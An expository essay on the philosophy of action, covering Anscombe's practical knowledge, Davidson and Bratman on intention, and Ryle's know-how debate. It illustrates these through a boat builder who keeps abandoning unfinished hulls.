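# Practical knowledge of single actions and the coherence of long-term plans

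## Single actions, long-term plans and the question between them

The philosophy of action deals with what people do, as opposed to what merely happens to them. Its standard examples are small actions, such as flipping a switch or buttering toast. Donald Davidson, whose essays of the 1960s and 1970s shaped much of the modern debate, mostly discussed actions of this size, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes as short, unbroken and already complete. But people also write novels and build boats, which take years and are interrupted by nights, holidays and other work.

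A person can do one small thing after another on purpose, know each time what she is doing, do it well, and still make no progress over several years. It is not obvious what, if anything, she lacks. She may lack a piece of knowledge, some further skill, or the habit of sticking to a plan, or she may just have had bad luck. Philosophers have theories about most of these possibilities, and the theories share a small vocabulary.

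### Intentional action

The usual starting point is a test from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). An action is intentional if one can ask the agent why she is doing it, in the sense of "why" used to request a reason for acting. As Anscombe admitted, this sense is hard to define without circularity, but examples help. Someone who knocks a cup off a table because a face at the window startled him can say what caused the accident, but he had no reason for knocking it off. Someone who kills a man and says "He killed my father" gives a reason, whether or not it is a good one.

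Some answers, chiefly "I was not aware I was doing that", show that the question does not apply. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of an agent who knows what she is doing only because she has noticed it, as one might notice one's foot tapping. But "For no particular reason" is an acceptable answer, and idle doodling still counts as intentional. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls Anscombe's approach "strikingly social" because it begins from a question that one person can put to another, whereas most of her rivals begin from mental states and what they cause.

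The test applies to an action only as described in a particular way. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame, reprints the passage in which Anscombe imagines a man sawing a plank. He is also sawing oak, cutting into one of Smith's planks and making the saw squeak. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's, even though sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action. Oedipus, similarly, struck a man intentionally and his father unintentionally with one blow. Philosophers therefore say that an action is intentional *under a description*.

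Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, gives the example that most later writers use. A man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. On Alvin Goldman's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains, turning on the light and alerting the prowler are separate actions, and the first "generates" the second. The difference matters little for long projects, because on both views the man alerts the prowler unintentionally.

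A more important disagreement is whether people bring about foreseen side effects intentionally. In Anscombe's best-known case, a man pumps water into a house's cistern from a source that someone has poisoned. Suppose he knows about the poison but says that he doesn't care about it and is only doing his job. For Anscombe, this is not the kind of answer that makes an action intentional, so he does not poison the household intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reaches the opposite verdict on much the same case, that he poisons them intentionally although he never intended to. People often foresee results of their work that they don't aim at, so the choice of usage affects how one describes a life. This report uses the narrower sense, in which an intentional action is something an agent does for a reason, under a description that she would accept as what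 she is doing.

### Ends and means

In the original version of the pump case, the man wants the poison to work because the people in the house lead a murderous regime. If asked why he is moving his arm, he says that he is operating the pump. If asked why again and again, he says that he is operating it to pump water, and pumping water to poison the inhabitants, so that better people will come to power. Each answer gives an *end*, something he is pursuing, and whatever he does for the sake of it is a *means*. Most of the answers describe what is happening at the pump now, but the last describes a future outcome that may never come about.

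Aristotle had already described ends that nest in this way in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Bridle-making serves riding, and riding serves strategy, whose end is victory. The end of shipbuilding is a vessel. He also distinguishes ends that are activities from ends that are products beyond the activity, and he holds that such a product is better than the activity that yields it. On that view, the point of a day of excellent shipbuilding lies mostly in the ship it helps to produce.

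Davidson explained how a single step connects an end to a means. When a cook adds sage to a stew with the intention of improving the taste, she must have a favourable attitude towards improving it and believe that adding sage will do so. Davidson calls this attitude a "pro attitude", a term that covers wants, duties, principles and passing fancies. In general, someone who does A with the intention of doing B favours doing B and believes that by doing A she will, or probably will, be doing B. The attitude and the belief must also be what leads her to act. If a cook drops the sage in because somebody jogged her elbow, she does not season the stew intentionally, even if she has the right attitude and belief.

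This standard is easy to meet. Davidson mentions a man who starts a war intending to end all wars. His belief that it will do so is false, but we still learn his reason for starting it. So an action can make sense from the agent's point of view without advancing her end at all.

Davidson also noticed that wants are general in a way that actions are not. If I turned on the light, I did it at a precise moment and in a particular manner, but any of an indefinite number of actions would have satisfied my want to turn it on. Larger ends, such as getting a boat, leave far more open, since many different boats would satisfy that want. Some ends, called *indeterminate ends*, do not even fully specify what would count as reaching them. For example, a person who sets out to write a good novel has to work out along the way what would make it good.

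### Acting now and planning for later

I may intend to start my car now, or intend to start it later today. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, calls the first intention present-directed and the second future-directed. A future-directed intention can exist without any action. Davidson's example is a man who intends to build a squirrel house but never cuts a board for it, unlike a man who is already nailing two boards together with that intention. Davidson first supposed that such "pure intending" would be easy to explain once he understood intentional action. He later found it the hardest of the notions to explain, and came to think that the others depended on it.

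His reason was that actions already under way involve intending to do things later. When someone writing the word "action" starts on the letter "a", the other five letters are still to come, and her attitude towards them seems much like her attitude towards the whole word a second earlier. Nearly everything people do takes time and has this structure.

An *extended action* is one that takes time and consists of other actions, often with gaps between them. "She is writing a letter" can be true while she is in the kitchen making a snack. The "is doing" form also doesn't imply that the action will be completed. "He is crossing the road" can be true of a man whom a car hits as he steps off the kerb, and "She is building a boat" can be true for years even if the boat is never finished.

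A *plan* is a settled, usually partial commitment about what to do later, which guides further reasoning and action. Bratman argues that plans coordinate a person's activities over time in ways that her ordinary desires do not. *Practical knowledge* is Anscombe's term for the knowledge an agent has, without observing herself, of what she is intentionally doing. If I am writing on a blackboard, I can say so without looking.

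*Know-how* is knowing how to do something, as distinct from knowing that something is the case. A carpenter may know how to plane this plank, with its awkward grain, this morning. She may also know how to plane planks in general, whatever the timber and the weather. This report uses "momentary know-how" for the first and "generalised know-how" for the second. These terms are not standard; the usual counterparts are *specific ability* and *general ability*, although philosophers dispute whether know-how is a form of ability.

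### The boat builder

A boat builder who works alone wants a boat that she can sail along the coast. She has the timber, tools and money she needs, and she is skilled enough that two years is ample time to build a boat of the size she wants. On any working day she is planing a plank or cutting a frame (one of the ribs that give a hull its shape), and she is doing it properly. If a visitor asks what she is doing, she can answer at once. If the visitor asks why, she says that the plank is for the hull and that she is building a boat.

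After two years she has three hulls in the shed, none of them close to floating. Each has a different design, so the frames of one will not fit another. No fire or rot set her back. She left the first hull for the second, and the second for the third, because each time the new design seemed better to her.

She successfully planed the planks she set out to plane, and her frames are true. Each of these actions was intentional, and each was a means to an end in the ordinary sense, since a boat needs planks and frames. But she has failed to build a boat, even though an inspector could go over all three hulls and find no bad work. The failure isn't final, since she could still pick one hull and finish it. But after two years she still has no boat, and the hours she has spent would have been enough to build one.

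All this depends on her wanting a boat. If she had wanted only to practise her joinery, or to spend her days at work she enjoys, the activity itself would have been her end and the three hulls would be no cause for complaint.

"Filling a shed with unfinished hulls" is a true description of what she did for two years. If asked why she was doing that, she might well say that she hadn't realised she was, or that she realised it only when she looked around the shed. Such answers show that an action is not intentional under that description, though all her hours of work were intentional under other descriptions. "Building a boat" is a stranger case, because it was her honest answer every day but she did not always mean the same boat.

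She may be flighty, like the people Aristotle describes as "pursuing each successive object, as passion directs", whom he says knowledge does not benefit. But we can just as easily imagine her as a sober person who weighed each change of design carefully. Three questions remain whichever she is.

Does knowing one's single actions amount to knowing one's longer course of action? There is a case for saying yes. A woman who planes a plank in order to build a boat, and who knows what she is doing and why, already knows about much more than the plank. But when a visitor asks what she is doing, she may answer as readily and sincerely in the second year as in the first, and neither of them could learn from her answer that she is now on her third hull.

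*Is general skill enough to direct a project?* She has the generalised know-how to carry out any step in any of the three designs. Someone who thinks that knowing how to build a boat consists in knowing how to do all the steps must say that she knows how to build one, and that the fault lies in her will or her planning. Someone else may hold that seeing a job through is a further thing one can know how to do. On that view, she lacks some know-how that we could not discover by watching her at the bench.

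A well-directed agent is one whose conduct over time is organised towards her ends. This builder's lack of a boat looks like good evidence that she is not well directed, but success does not seem to define a well-directed agent. Suppose a second builder changes designs just as she does, and finishes a boat only because his timber merchant runs out of the wood for all the other designs. A third works on a single hull for two years and loses it in a fire the week before the launch. If success were the measure, the second builder would be better directed than the third, which seems wrong.

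The same difficulty arises on a much smaller scale. Bratman, for a different purpose, describes an ambidextrous player who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to steer a missile into a target in each. He is equally skilled at both games, tries equally hard at both, and is equally doubtful of success in each. He hits one target and misses the other, but nothing in the way he directed his hands explains the difference. If success is the test of good direction, it has to be defined more carefully, perhaps as success that comes about through the agent's skill, or as success over many attempts. Much of the dispute is about whether any such refinement is good enough.

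## What an agent knows while acting

If a visitor asks the boat builder what she is doing, she can tell him without checking. The visitor would have to look at the plane, the shavings and the shape of the plank to work out that she is making part of a hull. Anscombe thought they know the same fact in different ways, and made the builder's way of knowing central to her account of intentional action.

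### Anscombe's account

People know many things about themselves without observation. I can usually say without looking whether my legs are crossed. Someone whose leg jerks as he drops off to sleep knows without observation that it jerked, but not what made it jerk. Someone who jumps at a bang knows both that he jumped and what made him jump. A person can have all this knowledge without doing anything intentionally, so the phrase "without observation" doesn't tell us what is special about knowing one's own actions. Schwenkler, in *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*, points out that the phrase is purely negative, and that Anscombe introduces it well before she explains what makes the knowledge practical.

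Anscombe's positive account starts from the answers the man at the pump gives to the question "Why?". She arranges the descriptions of what he is doing in a series from A, moving his arm, to D, poisoning the inhabitants. He does each thing in order to do the next, and D gives the intention of the whole.

The man need not have gone through the series in his head before he started. Anscombe is describing "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions". In Schwenkler's example, Vashti moves her hand to crack an egg, cracks the egg to make a soufflé, and makes the soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. She can give these reasons if someone asks, because she is acting on them.

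Anscombe holds that the man at the pump knows without looking what he is actually doing there, but she raises an obvious difficulty herself. If the pipe to the house has a hole in it, he isn't replenishing the water supply, however sure he is that he is. He then seems to know two separate things: his intention, which he knows without looking, and what is actually happening, which he can find out only by looking. Anscombe rejects this division, and she thinks it doesn't help to say that what he knows without looking is an inner act of will that sets his arm moving.

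Anscombe imagines a man who goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word. But suppose both include eggs and the basket has none. The detective has made a mistake in his record and should cross out the eggs, whereas the shopper has made a mistake in his shopping and should go back for them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the shopper's list relates to the basket as practical thought relates to action. The detective's list is the model for what Anscombe calls *speculative* thought, which has to fit the facts.

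Campbell's *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge* gives a simpler case. I think I am drinking my coffee, but I have picked up yours. When you tell me, I put your cup down and pick up mine, rather than just changing my mind about whose coffee it is and carrying on drinking, because what I did was wrong by the standard of what I thought I was doing. Anscombe found the same thought in Aristotle's successor Theophrastus: "the mistake is in the performance, not in the judgment".

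She also borrows a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". Anscombe means a *formal cause* in the Aristotelian sense, the arrangement that makes something the kind of thing it is, as its shape makes a lump of bronze a statue. She does not mean that a man could fill a cistern just by being sure that he was filling it. Vashti's movements amount to making a soufflé because Vashti understands them as steps towards one. Campbell adds that if I were drinking my coffee without being aware of it, I would not be drinking it intentionally, so my drinking it intentionally depends on my knowing that I am drinking it.

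Schwenkler thinks this is right but incomplete, because it doesn't explain how Vashti's understanding affects what her hands do. He adds Aquinas's idea that practical knowledge aims at producing something. An agent uses this knowledge to guide herself, and so to make sure she is acting as she means to. For example, if a piece of shell falls into the bowl, Vashti fishes it out.

Near the end of *Intention*, Anscombe considers a man who directs a project he cannot see. He knows what is going on because he gives the orders, which raises the question of what he knows if nobody carries them out. Many readers have taken her answer to be that practical knowledge is to some extent independent of what happens. Ozaltun argues that this is a misreading, and that the agent's knowledge is knowledge of what happens. Ozaltun's reading is more ambitious and also easier to test.

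### Whether an agent must know what she is doing

Many philosophers who follow Anscombe hold that someone does something intentionally only if she knows that she is doing it. In *Practical Knowledge First*, Pavese (2022) supports this view with a contrast from Gilbert Ryle. A clown who tumbles for an audience knows that he is tumbling, whereas a klutz who trips usually doesn't know it until it is too late.

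Davidson's counterexample is a man who presses hard as he writes, intending to make ten legible carbon copies at once. He doesn't know whether the pressure is reaching the tenth sheet, and he isn't confident that it is. But Davidson says that if the man is in fact making ten copies, he is certainly doing it intentionally.

Defenders of the strong claim deny this. Michael Thompson compares the man to someone who buys a lottery ticket, and Will Small compares him to an untrained runner attempting a four-minute mile. If any of them succeeds, he succeeds by luck. Thompson also finds the example odd, because someone who wanted ten copies would normally keep at it until he had ten, and he would know what he was doing the whole time. Davidson's man has only one attempt, as if he were under "some strange mafia threat".

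Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, think that these replies work only because Davidson gave the copier so little control. They replace him with the baseball player Albert Pujols. In 2003 Pujols hit safely in about 36 per cent of his official attempts, compared with about 26 per cent for the average player in the league. Suppose he intends to get a hit, believes as he swings that he is getting one, swings with great control, and gets it. Shepherd and Carter judge that he gets the hit intentionally, since he owes his success to years of practice, but that he doesn't know as he swings that he is getting a hit, because he fails nearly two times in three.

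They explain the difference by how much risk each notion allows. On a common view, a belief is knowledge only if it is *safe*, meaning that the person could not easily have been wrong, given how she formed it. Pujols could easily have been wrong. Intentional action allows more risk, since a skilled person may do something intentionally even though she often fails in similar circumstances.

Shepherd and Carter argue that the strong claim cannot be saved by denying that knowledge has to be safe, because other theories of knowledge lead to the same conclusion. On Ernest Sosa's theory, for example, a belief is knowledge only if the person gets it right through a highly reliable competence for forming true beliefs. If Shepherd and Carter had to put a number on "highly reliable", it would be closer to 90 per cent than to Pujols's batting average.

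Their everyday examples are more damaging than the baseball one. Beth cracks eggs into a bowl, intending not to let any run down the side, and often fails. Rick tries to shave over a rough patch of skin without drawing blood, and sometimes manages it. Schwenkler also accepts that people can act intentionally without knowing that they are doing so, but he thinks this is decidedly unusual and that in the standard case the agent knows. It is hard to agree that such cases are unusual when Beth's is so ordinary.

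Even so, Beth knows that she is cracking an egg, and Pujols knows that he is swinging a bat, so both examples are compatible with the weaker claim that an intentional agent must know what she is doing under *some* description. Shepherd and Carter leave this claim open. The boat builder easily meets this requirement, since she knows that she is planing a plank, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that she knows of any larger action she is performing.

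### What kind of knowledge it might be

Several philosophers have responded to such cases by rethinking what kind of knowledge an agent has. Campbell starts from Anscombe's remark that practical knowledge is knowledge "in intention". Most philosophers assume that knowing something requires believing it. Campbell thinks practical knowledge is an exception, because it involves an intention where ordinary knowledge involves a belief. She follows John Hyman in taking knowledge of a fact to be the ability to use it as a reason. She thinks either a belief or an intention can underlie that ability, so both kinds count as knowledge.

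This explains why the shopper corrects his basket and not his list, since an intention sets a standard for what one does. It also helps with the case of the carbon copier. His lack of confidence shows that he doesn't believe he is making ten copies, but he intends to make them, so on Campbell's view his lack of belief needn't prevent him from knowing. She thinks the case proves less than people usually suppose, though she doesn't argue the point in detail.

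The Pujols case is harder for Campbell. He has both the intention and the belief, but still doesn't seem to know, because the connection between his state of mind and the hit is too chancy. Replacing the belief with an intention doesn't strengthen that connection. Kim Frost, whom Shepherd and Carter quote, says that any kind of knowledge plausibly requires the knower's mind to agree with the facts non-accidentally. If so, Campbell still needs to explain how reliable an intention must be to count as knowledge.

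Pavese retains a role for belief but changes what the agent has to know. She distinguishes knowing that one is doing something from knowing that one is doing it *intentionally*. A dog searching for a buried bone may know that it is searching, but it probably has no concept of intentional action. Requiring only the first kind of knowledge also avoids circularity in explaining intentional action in terms of knowledge.

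The more demanding requirement, that anyone who does something intentionally knows he is doing it intentionally, faces a puzzle due to Juan Piñeros Glasscock. Hades orders Sisyphus to mop the floors of the Underworld with river water that is clean at noon but gets steadily dirtier, until by midnight it is filthier than the floors. At noon Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning, and at midnight he is not. Suppose that knowledge needs a margin for error, so that what someone knows must still be true in very similar situations. By the requirement, Sisyphus knows at noon that he is intentionally cleaning, so he must still be intentionally cleaning a moment later. The same reasoning applies at each later moment, so he must still be intentionally cleaning at midnight, which is false. On Pavese's version, he knows at noon only that he is cleaning. It follows that he is still cleaning a moment later,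 but not that he is doing so intentionally, so the reasoning can't be repeated.

Pavese sees that this simpler knowledge is not enough to make an action intentional. A clown who trips on the stairs on his way to the stage may realise, thanks to his professional experience, that he is tumbling, but he isn't tumbling intentionally. She therefore adds that to do something intentionally, one must know that one is doing something else *in order to* do it. A clown performing on stage knows that he is throwing his weight forward in order to tumble, but the clown who trips has no such knowledge.

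Whether this solves the problem of the carbon copier depends on what "in order to" implies. In the ordinary sense, he knows that he is pressing hard in order to make ten copies, whether or not the tenth comes out. But Pavese also holds that an agent can have an intention governing an action in progress only if she is performing that action. If pressing hard in order to make ten copies requires such an intention, the copier can't know his purpose without being in a position to know that the copies are coming out, and the original problem returns.

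Shepherd and Carter discuss an earlier proposal of hers, that agents need only know that what they are doing is sufficiently likely to succeed. An archer could know this even if a gust of wind might easily have spoiled his shot. They object with the imagined case of Ticha, a good but pessimistic basketball player. Her shots have a 50 per cent chance of going in, but she believes the chance is nearer 25 per cent. When she scores, she seems to do so intentionally, although her estimate of the odds was false.

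Kearl (2023), in *What we know when we act*, suggests that the knowledge needn't be anything the agent could state. He compares acting to inferring a conclusion from two premises. Someone who does this relies on knowing that the conclusion follows. This can't be a third premise, because she would then need a fourth to connect the third with the conclusion, and so on without end. Kearl holds that an agent similarly relies on knowledge that connects her reasons with what she does, and he calls it *ability-constituting knowledge*.

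Billy, a competent cyclist, sincerely tells people that to turn right you start by steering right. He then gets on his bicycle and turns right by first steering left, as all competent cyclists do. He turns intentionally because he is drawing on knowledge that he can't put into words. Al, who has never played darts, hits the bullseye with his first throw and misses with all the rest. He has no such knowledge, so he doesn't hit the bullseye intentionally.

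Kearl's proposal fits people who act well but can't explain well what they are doing. Some philosophers go further and hold that practical knowledge is knowledge of how to act. But Kearl explicitly sets aside the problem of success rates, so he doesn't say what to make of Pujols. The boat builder has plenty of the knowledge Kearl describes. She planes expertly, and unlike Billy she can also explain correctly what she is doing.

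### How much of a long action an agent knows

The builder is planing a plank to make a hull, making the hull to build a boat, and building the boat to sail along the coast. At some point in this series she stops describing what she is doing and starts describing what she hopes for.

Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, explains that the series goes only as far as the agent understands how one thing brings about the next. Anscombe's man at the pump understands how poisoned water will get rid of the rulers, but has no working idea of how their removal will lead to a perfect society. Anscombe says there is a "break" at this point, and the perfect society is not part of what he is doing. She doesn't require much understanding. I am not going upstairs to fetch a camera if I know it is in the basement, but someone ignorant enough may do a thing for the sake of a result that it could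 never bring about.

The builder easily passes this test. She understands how planks make a hull and how a hull becomes a boat, so building a boat comes before any break, and sailing it is only something she hopes to do later. On Anscombe's account, she therefore seems to know that she is building a boat in the same way she knows that she is planing.

But in her case, planing a plank is only a part of building a boat, whereas the pumping done by the man at the pump *is* his replenishing of the water supply, under another description. Small (2018), in *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge*, takes up this distinction from Thompson, who gives the example of breaking an egg, which can't be the same action as making an omelette because it is a proper part of it.

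Thompson suspects that nearly everything we do has parts of this kind. If I push a stone along a path, I first intentionally push it part of the way in order to push it the whole way. Several philosophers have objected to this argument, but nobody doubts that boatbuilding has parts, and most of those parts are still to come when the builder says what she is doing.

She can still know what she is doing, because she says "I *am building* a boat" and not "I *have built* one". The first form, called the *progressive*, can be true of an action that nobody ever completes. For example, a man was crossing the road even if a car hit him before he reached the other side. Thompson holds that practical knowledge always concerns something still in progress, and that its standing as knowledge "is not affected when the hydrogen bomb goes off".

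A prediction of failure doesn't rule out such knowledge either. "I intend to pump the water to the house, but I confidently predict that I will fail" sounds like a contradiction. Millgram compares it with G. E. Moore's example "It's raining, but I don't believe it", which is odd to say even though both halves may be true. In Anscombe's view, the direct contradiction of an intention is an opposing intention, such as that of someone who says "Oh no, you're not!" and sets out to stop you. So the builder can still be building a boat even if she suspects that she will abandon this hull as she did the others.

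This leniency has a limit, because something of the right kind must actually be happening. Suppose I close my eyes to write on a blackboard and the chalk makes no mark. Frost points out that "I am writing on the board" is then false, so I can't know it. The boat shed case meets the requirement because the frames are aligned and the planks fit.

On an ordinary day in her second year, the builder is doing things that are parts of building a boat. She does them in order to make a boat, and she understands how they lead to one. So she is building a boat, and she knows that she is. But this doesn't imply that she will ever finish it, or that she is getting closer to finishing at any particular rate. She can therefore have practical knowledge of a long action without making adequate progress in it.

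Schwenkler thinks that agents use their practical knowledge to guide themselves, but hers doesn't correct her because this guidance only keeps what she does in line with what she currently means to do. If a frame comes out crooked, she planes it or makes another. When she prefers a new design, she changes what she means to do, and her work then matches the new design as well as it matched the old one. Similarly, a shopper who rewrites his list in every aisle can keep his basket matching it and still come home without the ingredients for a meal.

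The builder also breaks no rule about means and ends by switching designs. As Millgram reads Anscombe, there are usually many ways to reach an end, and an agent is free to choose among them. If the pipe has a hole in it, the man can plug the hole or carry the water in a bucket. Similarly, the builder's second and third designs are other ways to get a boat. Any agent is free to make each of these switches, and the trouble comes only from how often she switches.

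### Whether she is still building a boat

Someone might object that this makes it too easy to count as building a boat. The man in the road would have reached the other side if the car hadn't hit him, but nothing has interfered with the builder, and if she is left alone she will start a fourth hull. Perhaps, then, she stopped building a boat some time ago and has only been making parts of boats since, in which case what she has been telling visitors is false.

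Small's earlier work, which Shepherd and Carter discuss, gives this reply some theoretical support. He argues that to know what one is doing, one must know that one will succeed, in the sense that success would be no accident and failure would be "some accident". He thinks that without some link of this kind between doing a thing and having done it, we could not make sense of the idea that anything is in progress. By that standard, the builder doesn't know that she is building a boat, because we should expect her not to finish, and so her failure would be no accident.

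Small's standard looks too strict as it stands. It would also be no accident if Pujols failed to get a hit, yet he gets hits intentionally. A builder who finished one hull in three would surely be building a boat each time she finished one. We also don't usually say that people who give something up were never doing it. Someone can say, "I was writing a novel, but I abandoned it." In her first month, with one hull in the shed and intending to finish it, the builder was clearly building a boat.

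The reply is more plausible about the third hull, or the tenth. But it is hard to say when she stopped building a boat, just as there is no clear moment when Sisyphus with his mop, who is cleaning the floor at noon and spreading filth at midnight, goes from one to the other. Anyone who says she has stopped must accept that for some time she couldn't tell whether she had, unless practical knowledge of a long action comes in degrees, as some philosophers hold.

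The answer may also depend on what she does later. Suppose two builders have each abandoned two hulls, and each spends today doing the same work on a third of her own. One will finish hers and the other will abandon hers in the spring, though neither is thinking of giving up now. If only the first is really building a boat, being the one at work is not enough for either to know that she is building one. Even the first, who is right, could easily have been wrong, so her belief is not safe by Shepherd and Carter's standard.

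Part of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in "she was building a boat for two years". This may mean that on every working day she was making some hull into a boat, though not necessarily the same hull each day, which is true on the lenient view. It may also mean that she was making the same hull into a boat on every working day, which is false on any view.

We can be lenient and allow that she knows she is building a boat, but then she can know this while getting nowhere. A stricter view is that she no longer knows it because it is no longer true. In that case she lost the knowledge without noticing any change at the bench, and she could not have discovered this by asking herself what she was doing and why. She would have had to look around the shed and count the hulls, as any visitor could.

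## Knowing how on one occasion and knowing how in general

In her second year, the boat builder knows how to build a boat, whether or not she still knows that she is building one. She could explain the work to an apprentice, and she knows it just as well on her days off. Because this knowledge doesn't depend on any one boat, it may seem a better candidate for what unifies two years of work.

The carpenter mentioned earlier knew how to plane an awkward plank one morning, and also how to plane planks in general. An agent has *momentary know-how* to do something if she knows a way to do it that suits her situation, so that her success in doing it that way would not be a fluke. She has *generalised know-how* if she would have momentary know-how in a large enough share of the situations in which people do that kind of thing. A carpenter may therefore know how to plane planks in general even if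 a single knotty plank baffles her, but not if she knows how to plane only dry pine. Both definitions rely on the idea of knowing a way to do something, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

### Ryle's case against knowledge of facts

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) complained that philosophers had concentrated on how people discover facts and neglected how they learn to do things. His opponent, the "intellectualist", thinks that someone who acts intelligently does two things, first considering a true proposition about how to act and then acting on it. Ryle thinks she does one thing in a certain manner, and he compares this to a tidy room, which needn't contain an extra piece of furniture that makes it tidy.

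Suppose a clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but plays as badly as before. The intellectualist may reply that the opponent hasn't really taken them in, and would play well if he thought of the right maxim at the right moment. But a stupid player is unlikely to think of it then. Even if he happens to, he may not see that it fits the position, or how to apply it.

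Ryle's regress argument starts from the fact that considering a maxim is itself something people can do cleverly or stupidly. If an act were intelligent only because an intelligent act of considering came before it, that considering would need another before it, and so on, and nobody could ever begin. He compares this to a world where nobody can get a loan because nobody has any money.

Ryle also uses a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's, which works in the same way as Kearl's point about inference. If a pupil can't see that a conclusion follows from its premises, his teacher won't help him by adding, as a further premise, that it does. Ryle concludes that knowing a rule of inference is being able to reason in accordance with it.

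The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs the main regress from three assumptions:

1. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
2. Anyone who does something employs her knowledge of how to do it.
3. Anyone who employs her knowledge of a proposition must contemplate that proposition.

Under these assumptions, someone who ties a knot must contemplate a proposition about knots. But contemplating is also something she does, so she must know how to do it, which requires her to know and contemplate a second proposition, and so on. She would have to contemplate infinitely many propositions to tie one knot. Ryle attributes this regress to the first assumption.

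Intellectualists reject the other two. The second is plausible only for intentional actions, since a man who trips uses no knowledge of how to tumble. But people often contemplate things without intending to. Carl Ginet argued against the third by observing that someone leaving a room may turn the knob and push the door automatically. She knows that this opens the door, and she acts on that knowledge without putting it into words, even silently.

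One can weaken the third assumption to require only that anyone who employs knowledge of a fact must know how to employ it. Jason Stanley replied that if using a fact takes know-how, using know-how should take further know-how, so Ryle would face a regress of his own. More recent critics of intellectualism appeal to performances that are intelligent but not intentional, such as remembering to check the blind spot when reversing a car. If calling the right fact to mind is a performance of this kind, it seems to draw on know-how, and the regress starts again. Some intellectualists answer that such a performance may be evidence of know-how without being guided by it, just as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. This is hard to believe of a good chess player, since choosing the right maxim for the position is a large part of her skill.

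Some scholars think that Ryle only wanted to show that people can act on knowledge without contemplating it first. If so, Ginet agrees with him. But in the 1945 address, Ryle says he will prove the stronger claim that knowing how can't be defined in terms of knowing facts. The regress argument doesn't prove that, because the intellectualist can give up the claim about contemplation and keep the claim about facts. The intellectualist must still explain what the stupid chess player is missing.

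### Knowing that something is a way to do it

In 2001 Stanley and Timothy Williamson offered an explanation of knowing how that begins with grammar. Someone who knows where a friend lives can answer a question correctly, and the answer is a fact. They think that knowing how to ride a bicycle is likewise knowing the answer to a question. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* quotes their definition for a cyclist called Hannah. She knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if, for some way *w*, she knows that *w* is a way for her to ride a bicycle and thinks of this fact under a "practical mode of presentation".

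The last clause deals with an obvious counterexample. A swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and tells me, truly, "That is a way in which you could swim too." I believe her, so I know, of that particular way to swim, that it is a way for me to swim, but I still don't know how to swim. Stanley and Williamson say that I know this fact only by thinking of the way as the one she pointed to, whereas a swimmer knows it practically. Similarly, someone may know a neighbour well by sight but not recognise a description of him.

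Critics suspect that thinking of a way "practically" is just knowing how to do it under another name. Stanley later tried to avoid the idea by requiring that the agent know how she could swim given her *present* physical state, not just how she could swim after lessons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that challenges this requirement. Mary, a good swimmer, loses her memory of how she swims, though her body is unchanged. She watches a film of herself swimming the previous day, and somebody tells her that this is how she can swim now. She correctly believes this, but she would still drown if she tried to swim.

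Pavese tries to clarify practical modes of presentation by comparing them with computer programs. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations a system can carry out, together with ways of combining them. Similarly, someone who thinks of swimming practically thinks of it as made up of instructions she can follow. This gives the idea some content, but it also means that anyone who thinks of a task practically is able to do it. If know-how consists in thinking of a task practically, nobody can know how to do something she is unable to do, yet there seem to be cases in which people do.

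Hornsby, in *Knowledge and Abilities in Action*, raises a different objection, about the "ways". Kim knows how to type, and types the word "Afghanistan" for the first time. Jo has never learnt to type, but he was told that "Afghanistan" was a good word to practise, and after several hundred attempts he types it perfectly with all the right fingers. An onlooker who points at their hands and says "That is a way to type" points at the same movements in both cases, but Jo knows only how to type "Afghanistan".

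In Hornsby's other example, an expert gardener called Clare is pruning roses. One moment she is cutting, and the next she is frowning at a stem and deciding where to cut. These events have almost nothing in common, but in both she shows the same knowledge of how to prune roses. Hornsby concludes that know-how can't always be knowledge about a way of doing something that one could pick out by pointing to a single event.

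An intellectualist could reply that Clare's way of pruning is a long, conditional procedure that includes looking and cutting, and that Kim's way of typing covers words she has never typed. The theory requires Kim to know such a way, but she doesn't have to display all of it when she types one word. But this makes generalised know-how very different from the single fact in the swimming lesson. Clare's way of pruning has to specify what to do with stems she hasn't seen yet, and she probably couldn't put most of it into words.

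Hornsby gives the example of English speakers, who end "dogs" and "cats" with different sounds, although few have noticed it. They follow a rule they couldn't state. She concludes that some know-how is not knowledge of facts, though she allows that in other cases people can say exactly how they do something, and so do know a fact about it.

Neither side has won outright, but both agree that memorising true sentences about chess or swimming isn't enough, and that a good player needn't recite anything to herself. Ryle adds that practice isn't enough either if it is mere drill. A circus seal can learn a complicated trick by drill and perform it faultlessly without using intelligence. A recruit learning to shoot learns what counts as a mistake and how to correct it, so he can go on to teach himself. Jo's typing is closer to the seal's trick than to the recruit's shooting.

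### General and specific ability

Philosophers who write about ability draw a parallel distinction. In the 1960s Tony Honoré distinguished a general sense of "can" from a particular sense that concerns a given occasion. Alfred Mele later made much the same distinction between general and specific abilities. He remarked that he was able to play golf, though he hadn't played for years, but that he wasn't able to play just then, because he was in his office, which was too small. A general ability is roughly what someone keeps as her situation changes, and a specific ability is what she can do in the situation she is in.

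On a traditional view, being able to do something means that one would do it if one tried. J. L. Austin raised a difficulty for this view with the example of a golfer who misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. The golfer tried and missed, but he may well be right that he could have holed it.

Romy Jaster's account handles this case by counting successes. She holds that an agent has an ability to do A if and only if she does A in a sufficient share of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do A. In symbols, with all the situations drawn from the relevant ones,

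share of success = (situations in which she intends to do A and does it) ÷ (situations in which she intends to do A),

and she has the ability if this share reaches some threshold.

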